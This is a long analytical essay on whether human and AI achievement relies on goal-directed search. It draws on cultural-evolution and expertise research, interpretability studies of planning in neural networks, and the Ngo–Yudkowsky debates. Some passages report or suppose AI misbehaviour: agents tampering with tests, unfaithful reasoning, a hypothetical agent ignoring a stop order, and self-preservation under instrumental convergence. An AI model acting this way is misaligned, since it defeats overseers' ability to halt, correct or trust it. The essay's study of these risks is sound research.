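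She didn't think people needed a special reason to fail, such as a fear of success. A randomly chosen eight-year-old fails a calculus test because most possible answers are wrong and nothing guides the child to the right ones. Likewise, most courses of action achieve little, and neither evolution nor culture has pushed people hard enough towards the few that would work well. Reasoning doesn't automatically solve this problem, because it doesn't directly control the systems that motivate us. Someone can know that the glass floor of a tall building is safe and still be afraid to step on it. Walking across it often enough may reduce the fear, but people don't automatically train themselves in this way either.

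Some of this neglect is sensible if thinking takes limited time and effort, as Lieder and Griffiths assume. Keeping records of which hobbies you enjoy might also spoil them. The neglect in the salary example is harder to excuse. If five hours of comparison led someone to a job that paid $2,000 a year more for 30 years, each hour would be worth $12,000.

Salamon relied on examples and her own estimates, not measurements, but her argument fits Yudkowsky's claim well. If people achieve less than they could because they don't search, then searching matters. But her argument doesn't explain how much people achieve without searching. The two-finger typist still finishes the letter, and people who never plan strategically still feed their families and hold down jobs. They copied much of what they do from other people.

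### Methods that nobody understands

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide, to show how well copying can work. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the root to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid and leave the solids to stand for two days before baking them. Boiling alone would remove the bitter taste and prevent immediate sickness, but enough poison could remain to harm people over many years.

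A woman who tried leaving out the slow steps would save hours of work every day and see nothing go wrong. The evidence available to her would favor the shorter method, although it could ruin her family's health. She does better by copying her mother, even if neither of them knows about the cyanide. Henrich's explanation is cultural selection: people copy the successful and the healthy, so useful methods spread and improve over generations without anyone having to know why they work.

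Many researchers credit people's superior causal reasoning for tools such as bows and kayaks. Others think that such tools have too many interacting features for anyone to understand, and that people arrived at them by keeping small improvements. Derex, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) describe this second view in *Causal understanding is not necessary for the improvement of culturally evolving technology*, and test in a laboratory whether a technology can improve that way.

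Their technology was a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping rail. Participants could slide a weight along each spoke to make the wheel faster. According to CNRS, the French national research organisation, the wheel goes faster if the weights are closer to the axle, and it accelerates more if its centre of mass starts higher up.

The effect of moving the weights inwards follows from the conservation of energy. When a balanced wheel rolls down a drop of height h without slipping, its speed v at the bottom is given by

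v² = 2gh / (1 + I / mr²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, m the wheel's mass, r its radius and I its moment of inertia, which is larger when the mass is further out. If moving the weights in reduces I from ½mr² to ¼mr², the speed rises by almost 10%, because less of the energy goes into making the wheel spin.

Students took part in chains of five. Each had five attempts, and the next student in the chain saw the settings and speeds of the last two. Each student was also tested on ten pairs of wheels, predicting which wheel in each pair would be faster. The wheels differed in their moment of inertia in five pairs and in the position of their centre of mass in the other five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but the students' understanding did not improve. The researchers had registered both predictions in advance.

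In a second version, each student could also write down a theory for the next. Derex and colleagues found that this had no noticeable effect on how quickly the wheels improved. Most students wrote simple theories about one obvious feature. Students who inherited such a theory explored fewer kinds of setting, so passing on a theory could narrow the search.

François Osiurak and colleagues challenged the result in 2021. They partly repeated the experiment, found that understanding did increase as the wheel improved, and argued that people need technical reasoning to improve technology. The two experiments conflict, so the question remains open. Research outside the laboratory suggests something in between. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania how their bows work and found that the hunters understood some but not all of the mechanics.

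The ten-pair test may also miss knowledge useful for adjusting one wheel. Someone who has noticed that sliding the top weight inwards helped last time can predict that sliding it further may help again, without being able to say anything general about inertia. That person is still using a world model, even if it is partial or wrong. The experiment therefore shows at most that people can improve a technology without understanding it correctly, not that they can improve it without predicting outcomes.

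The students were also searching in a more basic sense. They knew they wanted a faster wheel, tried different settings, saw the speed of each and decided what to try next. In Demski's terms, the chain of students was a selection process. A fast wheel at the end depended on both the last student's choices and those of four other people. The group therefore did much of the searching, and the experiment refutes Yudkowsky's claim only if the search has to happen in the head of the person who succeeds.

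In the manioc case, perhaps no woman ever compared the long method with the short one and chose by the results. Families that used the long method may have stayed healthier, so more people copied them. The search would then have happened in the past, as with the spider's web, but with the result passed on through customs instead of genes. The woman's own ability to choose by outcomes would explain very little of what she achieves.

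Planning may partly be a custom too. A pupil near the end of school may start comparing universities because everyone else in the class is doing it. The comparison can still be real and can change where the pupil goes, but other people have decided when to plan and which options to consider.

### Experts who don't compare options

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about hard decisions they had made at fires, and found that the commanders had usually thought of one option and carried it out. The researchers had expected them to compare two options rather than many. Experts would seem the most likely people to choose by comparing outcomes, since they know most about what their actions lead to.

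Klein describes a lieutenant who took his crew into a house to put out what looked like a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was hotter than it should have been, and the fire was strangely quiet. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and soon afterwards the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement beneath them. He had acted because the situation didn't fit the patterns he knew, without weighing staying against leaving.

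Klein's theory of such decisions includes prediction, however. When a commander had time, he imagined carrying out the first action that came to mind. If he foresaw a problem, he changed the action or went on to another. Like the players who took the first bet that paid enough, he judged each option on its own rather than comparing it with others. The interviews also depend on memory, and a commander may not remember an option he considered for half a second.

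Chess allows closer study because researchers can record what players say as they think and check the quality of their moves. In a study published in 1946, Adriaan de Groot asked players of different strengths to think aloud over the same positions. Grandmasters found better moves than weaker experts, but they did not look much further ahead or consider many more moves. They were far better at recalling a position they had seen for a few seconds. In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon found that this advantage nearly disappeared when the pieces stood in random places, so strong players seem to recognise familiar arrangements rather than have better memories in general.

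Later studies found a larger role for search. In 2004, Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet gave chess players difficult positions and found that stronger players searched more and looked further ahead. Skilled four-in-a-row players also plan further ahead. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues used a chess program to score the first move each player mentioned and the move the player finally chose. Both experts and weaker players improved on their first idea by thinking longer.

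Time limits give a rough measure of how much that extra thought is worth. When Garry Kasparov was world champion, he sometimes played several strong opponents at once, which left him much less time for each move. In 1996, Gobet and Simon estimated that he then played about 100 rating points below his normal level. Under the formula that chess federations use, the expected score of a player rated 100 points higher is

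1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)) = 0.64

so the ordinary Kasparov would have taken about 64% of the points against the hurried one. That is a clear difference, but the hurried Kasparov was still among the strongest players in the world. He could still look ahead a little, so the comparison doesn't separate recognition from search completely. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) added that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones.

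This kind of recognition is itself a stored result of past learning. Daniel Kahneman and Klein agreed in 2009 that people can trust an expert's intuition only if the expert works in a regular environment and has had enough chances to learn from feedback. A fire commander has seen how hundreds of fires turned out, while someone who forecasts wars gets little feedback, and only years later. Expertise therefore seems to combine past search with search at decision time, in proportions that depend on the problem and the time available.

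### An argument about novices and competition

In January 2026, two readers disagreed about what such findings mean after Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published the essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. The two readers argued under habryka's *Dario Amodei – The Adolescence of Technology*, a LessWrong forum post sharing the essay. Their argument began with Amodei's doubts that AI models pursue a single goal in a clean, consequentialist way.

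A reader who defended Amodei contrasted consequentialist reasoning with "shaped cognition", in which training has made the right response come naturally. The reader thought that people clearly have both, since nobody could have reached the Moon without consequentialist reasoning. But the reader said that research on expertise shows that in most established fields, working things out from consequences is error-prone and typical of novices, while experts see what to do and do it. The reader also said that in daily life people mostly do what everyone else does, which often works better than reasoning from scratch. The reader added that the two kinds of thinking mix, because trained responses involve small pieces of consequentialist reasoning, and such reasoning relies on training for the strategies it considers.

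A critic of the essay replied that these were the wrong examples to learn from. People fail or do moderately well for many reasons, so finding that some of them reason badly about consequences isn't informative. The critic wanted to look at settings with fierce competition and no artificial limits on time or resources, where a few people succeed or fail enormously.

The defender's point about novices fits the fire commanders better than it fits chess players. A beginner who tries to calculate everything will make mistakes that a trained player avoids by recognising the position, but stronger players also calculate more when the position is hard. The mark of a novice may therefore be searching with poor stored judgements rather than searching itself.

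Competition rewards whatever works, so it is a reasonable place to look for goal-directed search. But it also selects among the competitors, so an outlier's success can come from that selection rather than from the outlier's thinking. If 1,024 investors each bet on ten coin tosses, on average one of them will win all ten without any method. A fairer test would be whether the same people keep winning when they start again in new circumstances. Serious chess is also highly competitive, and much of the success in it comes from recognizing familiar patterns. The critic could exclude chess because its rules artificially limit the players, but that condition would also exclude nearly every setting in which anyone can measure how people decide.

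### Whether the claim can be falsified

Each of the rival explanations can also be used to support Yudkowsky's claim. The commander's intuition came from fires that went well or badly, the manioc recipe from families that thrived, and the fast wheel from settings that earlier students had kept. If "shadowing consequentialism" covers every method that some process selected for its results, then luck is the only way to succeed without it.

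In their first conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed which AI systems are possible. Yudkowsky said it would contradict his model of intelligence if problems he took to be searches for high-scoring results turned out not to be search problems. He also said that his model rules out very little. But a person can solve a search problem without searching, as the woman who copies her mother's recipe does.

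One defence is that consequentialism is an ideal, like the Carnot engine. In *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*, an imagined speaker makes this case for exact probability calculations, which describe the best possible answer even when nobody can perform them. But engineers can measure an engine's losses. The closest equivalent for people is Choi and colleagues' score, which estimates the share of a budget that someone wasted, and a person who follows a fixed rule can get a perfect score.

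In a later exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the idea that abstractions get messier when they meet the real world. Yudkowsky replied that people learn very little from this truism unless it lets them predict which way other things will change. His own claim that people "partially imperfectly" shadow consequentialism should meet the same standard. Without further detail, it can explain any success as shadowing and any failure as imperfection.

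Testing the claim requires fixing the goal in advance and saying where the search is supposed to happen. People can succeed by habit or by copying a recipe, so not all human success needs search at decision time. A more limited version of the claim says that people need such search when circumstances change and no stored method fits. Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed on a test of this kind for an AI system that has only memorised patterns, which is to give it an example slightly outside what it learned and see whether it fails. Experimenters could do the same with the wheel after five students have improved it. They could make the rim much heavier or change the slope so that the best setting is different, and see whether the next student's first attempt takes the change into account.

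The Moon landing is one of the best cases for this limited version. In 1962, NASA compared several ways of getting there, including flying one huge rocket straight to the surface and sending a small lander down from a ship orbiting the Moon. It chose the lander before anyone had tried any of them, so the choice could not have come from past rewards for landing on the Moon. The engineers still relied on designs and habits that had worked in earlier rockets. If people could regularly succeed at projects this new using only such designs and habits, without predicting and comparing outcomes, even the limited version would be false.

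## Search and rules of thumb inside AI systems

Researchers mostly have to infer human planning from people's choices, timing and eye movements. With an artificial neural network, they can also examine the mechanism. A network turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. Its weights are the numbers set during training, and its activations are the temporary numbers it computes for each input. Researchers can record the activations, change some of them and run the network again from exactly the same point, which they can't do with a person.

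Training adjusts a network's weights to make its outputs score better, so every trained network is the product of a search. Whether the network also searches when it acts depends on the network and the task.

### The 2019 definition of an optimizer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it keeps water in the bottle.

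"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimizer. A trained network that is itself an optimizer is a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word proposed as the opposite of "meta". Its objective may differ from the one its makers used in training. Suppose they reward an agent for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things will earn the same reward. If the next maze has blue doors and some red objects, the agent that looks for red things will skilfully plan a route to the red objects instead of the doors.

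Hubinger and his colleagues illustrated the idea with natural selection, which produced plants that only run heuristics and humans whose brains also search, often for things other than spreading their genes. They called the analogy evocative but did not expect it to hold up under close scrutiny. They also assumed that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

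### A network that learned to plan

The best-studied candidate for a mesa-optimizer is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained the network by rewarding it for progress. They gave it no explicit model of the game and no planning procedure, but it had a memory and could run its layers several times before each move. It solved more puzzles when the researchers made it wait for a few steps at the start. This looks like planning, though complicated learned rules might produce the same behaviour.

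Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside an agent of this design. They hypothesized that the network represents, for each square of the board, which way it will next push a box off that square (up, down, left, right or never). They recorded the network's activations over 3,000 games and trained a probe, a very simple classifier, to predict these answers. Each layer has 32 activations per square, so the probe has 160 weights, 32 for each of the five answers. On new puzzles, the probe did far better than one given only the board, so it was using information the network had already computed.

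The probe's predictions, drawn as arrows, formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles the arrows first followed a blocked route, then switched to a longer, open one. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and his colleagues also altered the plan. They made puzzles with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations along the short route, and its weights for the direction of the long route to the activations at the start of that route. The agent then walked the long way in 90 to 99% of the puzzles, depending on which layer they altered. When they altered the plan for a box instead, the agent pushed it the long way in 56 to 81%. Adding random numbers of similar size produced these detours in at most 34% of cases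 on average. Changing the agent's internal path therefore changed its route, and this kind of evidence is still missing for the rats whose place cells trace a path to the goal.

A network can have a plan without having compared it with others. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) drew this distinction in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. They trained a similar network and found a plan that predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did. But they could not find a stored value for each plan or any sign of several plans at once. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the best predicted outcome.

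Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined the same network's weights and reached a different conclusion. The network's memory consists of 96 channels, each of which is a grid of activations the size of the board. In 59 of them, a high activation on a square marks part of a planned path, such as "a box will go right from here". When the researchers erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of puzzles the agent solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. The network builds a path as follows:

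1. It marks possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets.
2. It extends these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it.
4. If two paths leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

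When the researchers cut the connections that carry out this suppression, both paths stayed active. They concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

The discovery of competing paths removes one reason for the doubts of 2024. Another remains, because the network doesn't seem to calculate how good each complete plan would be. Its training penalised every step, yet its activations don't record how long a path is. The network usually chooses a short path because the path's two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. The network therefore searches at decision time in a limited sense. It generates alternative paths and tests whether they are possible, but ranks them partly by which one connects first.

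The network also passes one of the tests for a planner, since Bush and colleagues give examples in which its plan changed when walls appeared or disappeared. A devaluation test would be harder to run, because nothing on the board could show that a target had become worthless. The results may not apply to other networks. This network's memory has the same shape as the board, which makes a route easy to store and easy for researchers to find. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a network without that kind of memory and in a second game, but they left open whether networks in general learn to plan.

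### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it writes a rhyming couplet, it could improvise until the end of the second line and then look for a rhyme, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Ngo asked whether he searches when he writes a poem, and researchers can test the same question in a language model by checking which of these it does.

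Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by Anthropic. They gave it the first line of a poem, ending in "grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Single neurons are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a replacement model that imitates the original with 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable concept. They then traced how the features affected one another. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line.

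When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed words in the middle of the line so that they led to "habit" instead. The researchers could also make the model write a new line ending with an unrelated word, such as "green", by injecting features for that word. The intervention worked only when applied at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

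The model was therefore working backwards from an intended ending to the words that would lead there. This is backward chaining over a few words, and it matches Ngo's description of himself. The experiment gives less evidence about how the model chose "rabbit" over "habit". A stored association could have favoured one of them without the model comparing the lines they would lead to.

The method used by Lindsey and colleagues has gaps too. They found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated, and they say the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. Their published examples are successes. The replacement model is also an imperfect copy of the original, so the most convincing evidence comes from experiments in which they changed the original model and examined the text it then produced.

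Later studies tested more models. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of models in more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the coming rhyme from the activations at the end of the first line, and more clearly in larger models. But when they replaced those activations, they found that only the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 relied on that information. In *What's the Plan?* (2026), by contrast, researchers could change the rhyme or the answer to a question in many models by steering, or adding a chosen signal to the activations.

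Both results can be true. A strong artificial signal may change what a model writes even if the model doesn't use such a signal on its own. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* therefore sets a stricter condition for planning, that one internal representation must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this condition in simple phrases, as when a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" rather than "a". In couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones rarely plan far ahead.

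### Arithmetic by many overlapping rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reports that four language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a procedure such as adding the units, carrying the one and adding the tens.

The researchers first had to find the parts of a model that matter for arithmetic. They gave it a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activation of one component with its value from a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the right answer became less likely, the component mattered. In Llama3-8B, the model they studied most closely, 200 neurons in each of the later layers (about 1.5% of the neurons in a layer) were enough to account for most of its arithmetic.

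Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes every number in that range slightly more likely. Suppose a second neuron boosts numbers ending in 8 and a third boosts numbers from 140 to 160. Each boosts many wrong answers, but the only number all three boost is 158, the answer to 226 − 68.

When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on the problems that fit the pattern fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Other rules still favoured the right answer, so accuracy didn't fall to zero. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem lowered accuracy much more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply. On average, the problems the model got wrong matched more rules than the problems it got right,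 but those rules gave the correct answer a slightly weaker push.

The researchers chose the categories of rule themselves, so they may have imposed a human pattern on the neurons. 9% of the important neurons fitted no category. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, and a model that reads numbers digit by digit might learn something closer to the method taught in school.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mixture in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the one, which is a correct method but not the one they had found inside it.

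These rules are weaker fragments than the valid steps in Yudkowsky's comparison with arithmetic. A rule that favours every number between 150 and 180 doesn't guarantee a true conclusion, so the model makes mistakes.

### How hard language models try

Looking inside a network takes a great deal of work, so other researchers measure behaviour. A low score on a task may mean that a model lacks the ability or that it has the ability and doesn't use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two with this measure:

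goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, or 0.8 cm for an 8 cm block. Averaging 16 measurements reduces this to 0.2 cm, because the standard deviation is divided by the square root of the number of measurements.

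The researchers first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block and recorded its errors. They used these errors to simulate how tall a tower the model would build if it measured just as carefully during the larger task. If random towers averaged 15 cm, the simulated towers 18 cm and the model's actual towers 17 cm, the model would score (17 − 15) / (18 − 15) = 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its measuring allows.

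They tested eight models in March and April 2025, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when the measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, then moved on after taking one. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but not enough for it to make full use of its abilities. The models ranked in roughly the same order on different tasks, so the measure seems to capture something about the model and not just about building towers.

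This closely resembles how Salamon described people neglecting their own goals, though the cause may be different. Developers often train models to give short answers and finish promptly, and a model that stops measuring may be following that training. Everitt and colleagues measured only how far the models pursued the goal in the instructions. They also left out reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, because these kept making up their measurements.

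*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) adds probes to tests of this kind, to check whether an agent's activations contain information about the goal before and after it reasons. The agent did equally well when the researchers transformed the environment without making the task harder, and it could handle tasks that required intermediate goals. But its behaviour was affected by irrelevant objects that resembled a goal, which a planner with an accurate world model would have ignored.

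### Consistent preferences

Another approach is to test whether a model's choices fit a utility function. *Utility Engineering* (2025) computes utilities from language models' stated preferences between many pairs of outcomes, and reports that the models have coherent value systems that go beyond repeating biases in their training data.

As with people, coherent choices do not show that a model searches for the outcomes it ranks highly. If the model must choose one of two outcomes every time, its answers also can't show whether it has any of Thornley's preferential gaps. It may have learned from human writing which opinions go together, and so state consistent preferences without acting to bring about those outcomes in other tasks. A better test would give the model a task in which it could quietly favour an outcome it had ranked highly, but would do the task less well as a result, and see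 whether it did so.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

If a capable AI system goes wrong, it might be pursuing the wrong goal or it might be pursuing no goal in particular. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to tell these apart by giving a model the same problem many times and splitting its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. Suppose the right answer is 0. A model that answers 2 and 4 equally often has an average of 3, so its bias² is 9, its variance is 1 and its error, the sum of the two, is 10. A model that answers −3 and 3 equally often has no bias and a variance of 9. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0.1 for the first model and 1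 for the second. Error-incoherence concerns whether a model repeats its mistakes, while coherence in the theorems about utility concerns whether its preferences are consistent with each other.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Models reason longer partly because some questions are harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Even then, attempts with more reasoning than the median were more incoherent than the others, although they were about as accurate.

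Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors became less consistent or stayed about the same, and that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks came closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as size increased. The networks seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path towards it.

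Variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. Suppose a small model has a bias² of 60 and a variance of 40, and a larger one has a bias² of 2 and a variance of 10. The variance has fallen by three-quarters, yet error-incoherence has risen from 0.4 to 0.83. A system that has a goal can also make scattered errors. A student who badly wants to pass an exam will still guess on the questions they can't answer, and their guesses will vary if they sit it again.

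Hägele and colleagues acknowledge another limit. Their tasks had clear right answers, and they believe that training had not rewarded the models for anything substantially different. If developers reward the wrong thing, bias could come to account for most of the error as models improve. So the results are evidence against the expectation that more capable models will automatically make more consistent mistakes, but they don't rule out a model that has learned a wrong goal and pursues it well. All the models tested in this study and in Everitt's are also weaker than the best models of late 2026.

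### Search in written reasoning

Developers now train many language models to write out their reasoning before they answer. A model asked to plan a journey might list a train, a coach and a flight, work out when each would arrive, reject the coach because it gets in too late, and recommend the train. It has then generated possible actions, predicted their results and compared them. If the comparison determines the recommendation, this is search at decision time, even if the network writes each word by applying stored rules. The search takes place in the text, which also serves as memory, so the model can return to an option it listed a page earlier.

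What the network has stored still affects which options the model writes down and how it judges them, much as a chess player's experience affects which moves come to mind. A model that never lists the flight can't choose it, however carefully it compares the other options.

The written comparison also may not determine the model's choice. Miles Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that when they biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote reasoning that justified it. *What's the plan?* points out that a model that does this must already have been considering the answer before it wrote the reasons. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it adds numbers similarly differs from the mechanism it uses. Researchers can test whether a written comparison determines the choice by editing it. If they change the train's arrival time to midnight and the model still recommends the train,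 the comparison wasn't determining the choice.

Hägele and colleagues found that a larger reasoning budget improved models' results and, for all but one model, slightly reduced error-incoherence. They suspect that the models got better at going back and fixing mistakes. Averaging the answers from several independent attempts had a clearer effect. With E attempts by o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to 1/E while bias stayed the same, so four attempts would leave a quarter of the variance.

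Tools let a model try things out. A model that writes a program can run it, read the error message, change a line and run it again until the tests pass. This is selection in Demski's sense, and it works even if the model predicts badly, because running the program shows the real result. It depends on being able to undo a failed attempt. An agent that has sent an email or deleted a file can't undo it, so, like the missile, it has only one attempt.

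Search by trial can also find methods that nobody intended. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents had used unauthorised means to pursue an evaluation's outcome. A model can pass a set of tests by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests, and a search that scores only the result gives both methods the same score.

### Resemblances to human fragments

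The Sokoban network is the closest match to Yudkowsky's account of where human planning came from. Training by reward was itself a search, and it produced a network that searches on its own, though nobody had built a planner into it. The network abandons unpromising routes early, as the players who pruned their plans did, but it drops a route because an obstacle blocks it, whereas those players dropped plans that involved losses. It also extends many paths across the board at once, while the models that best describe human players of four-in-a-row follow one promising line at a time.

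The rules a language model uses for arithmetic resemble heuristics in that each uses only part of the information. The model adds up many small contributions from these rules, which makes it more like the multiple regression that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used for comparison than like take-the-best, which stops at the first cue that separates two cities.

When a model reasons in writing and can use tools, it seems to work more like Klein's fire commanders. It drafts a program from familiar patterns and then tests it, just as the commanders tested an action by imagining it, except that the model can run the program.

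People and models differ most in where their goals come from. A person's hunger or wish for approval carries over from one task to the next. In Everitt's experiments, the goal was a sentence in the instructions, which the researchers could replace by typing another. Training may also give a model lasting tendencies, such as a preference for finishing quickly, but these would be closer to habits or shards.

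Comparisons of consistency between people and models are weaker, because nobody can put a person back in the same state 30 times to see how their answers vary. Hägele and colleagues therefore relied on a survey in which one group ranked humans, animals, organisations and AI models by intelligence and another ranked them by coherence. Those that seemed more intelligent to the first group tended to seem less coherent to the second. This result describes people's opinions of clever agents, and may partly reflect how much more they know about the many different things such agents do.

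## What the human case tells us about AI agents

People are the most capable planners anyone has studied, so arguments about future AI often start from them. Yudkowsky takes human success as a sign of what stronger minds will be like. Others point out that most people will stop what they are doing if a colleague asks. Both arguments depend on which human features AI systems will share.

### Instrumental convergence and corrigibility

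Suppose a company asks an AI agent to move its customer records to a new database, and halfway through a manager tells it to stop. Finishing the job has a utility of 10, and leaving it half done has a utility of 4. If the agent ignores the manager, it has a 90% chance of finishing, so carrying on is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 9.4, while stopping is worth 4. A purely goal-directed agent that cares about nothing else will carry on, even though it has no fear of being switched off.

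Instrumental convergence is the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation, gaining resources and keeping their present goals, because these help with almost any goal. An agent trying to cure a disease would therefore pursue much the same intermediate aims as one trying to make paperclips.

An agent is corrigible if it lets people stop it or change its goals and is otherwise still useful. It is hard to make an agent corrigible by adjusting its utilities. If the company makes being stopped worth 12, the agent does better by provoking the manager into stopping it. If the company gives stopping and carrying on exactly equal utility, the agent has no reason to keep the stop button working. In the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky recalled a workshop where people spent several days inventing more complicated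 schemes, none of which survived criticism.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that people also use "corrigible" more loosely, for any powerful AI that is safe even though its values aren't exactly right. An agent can be corrigible in one sense but not the other. People, for example, resist being killed or brainwashed, so they aren't corrigible in the narrow sense, but they aren't trying to wipe out everybody else.

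### The work and the way it is done

Yudkowsky's argument from humans to AI can be set out like this:

1. People succeed at hard tasks because the fragments in their minds approximate consequentialism.
2. The harder the task, the less the parts of a mind can afford to work against each other.
3. Developers will build AI systems for tasks harder than any that people can do.
4. So capable AI systems will, by default, be more consequentialist than people are.

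Yudkowsky illustrated the second premise with a money pump in which someone pays five apples for something on Monday, trades it for two oranges on Tuesday, then trades the oranges for four apples, losing one apple overall. Training that penalises such losses makes the parts of a mind fit together better. He compared the result to a laser, in which the photons all travel in the same direction.

Soares used the laser to explain why corrigibility is difficult. A plan that reaches a distant target has to correct for whatever gets in the way, just as someone aiming a laser through fog would have to keep refocusing it. The database agent has to cope with crashed servers and lost passwords. A manager who says "stop" is also an obstacle, but the only one the company doesn't want the agent to correct for. Yudkowsky called this a good analogy.

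People often succeed without searching when they act, so the first premise is true only if "approximating consequentialism" includes using rules shaped by past results. But then an AI system might also do hard work with stored rules. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might conceivably design microscopic machines using a huge number of overlapping shallow patterns, much as a beaver builds dams, without ever learning enough to understand the people around it. He counted this among the more plausible miracles and did not expect it to happen.

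The second premise is also weaker than it looks. Thornley's agent has gaps in its preferences but loses nothing in trades, so a mind can avoid defeating itself without having a single utility function. And a task may be hard because it needs speed or memory, and a system can have more of either without being more consistent in what it wants.

Yudkowsky said that the danger comes from the work a system does, not how it does it. A program that prints "Hey Richard, go save the world!" has output a plan for saving the world, but it is safe because it did no difficult work. To produce a plan that would succeed, a system has to find a path through a complicated world to a particular outcome, and an equally effective path could lead to a terrible one.

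Ngo accepted this for extremely capable systems. For AI only somewhat beyond people, he asked whether training could make it spend 99% of its time on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out its plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI capable of designing such machines would be lethal if it spent 1% of its time working out how to kill its operators, and would be safe only if it spent too little time on this to finish the thought.

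This reply assumes that an AI that completes the thought will act on it. People often think of harmful plans and reject them. A system that ranks plans only by whether they achieve the goal would have no reason to reject a plan for being harmful, so whether it acts on one depends largely on what else affects its choice.

### A planner for hypothetical problems

Ngo suggested a system that takes a goal and a description of a situation, which could be hypothetical, and outputs a plan. It would have to reason about consequences to find a good plan, but Ngo did not think this made it a consequentialist. In his view, a consequentialist also uses its problem-solving skill to choose actions that achieve its own goals.

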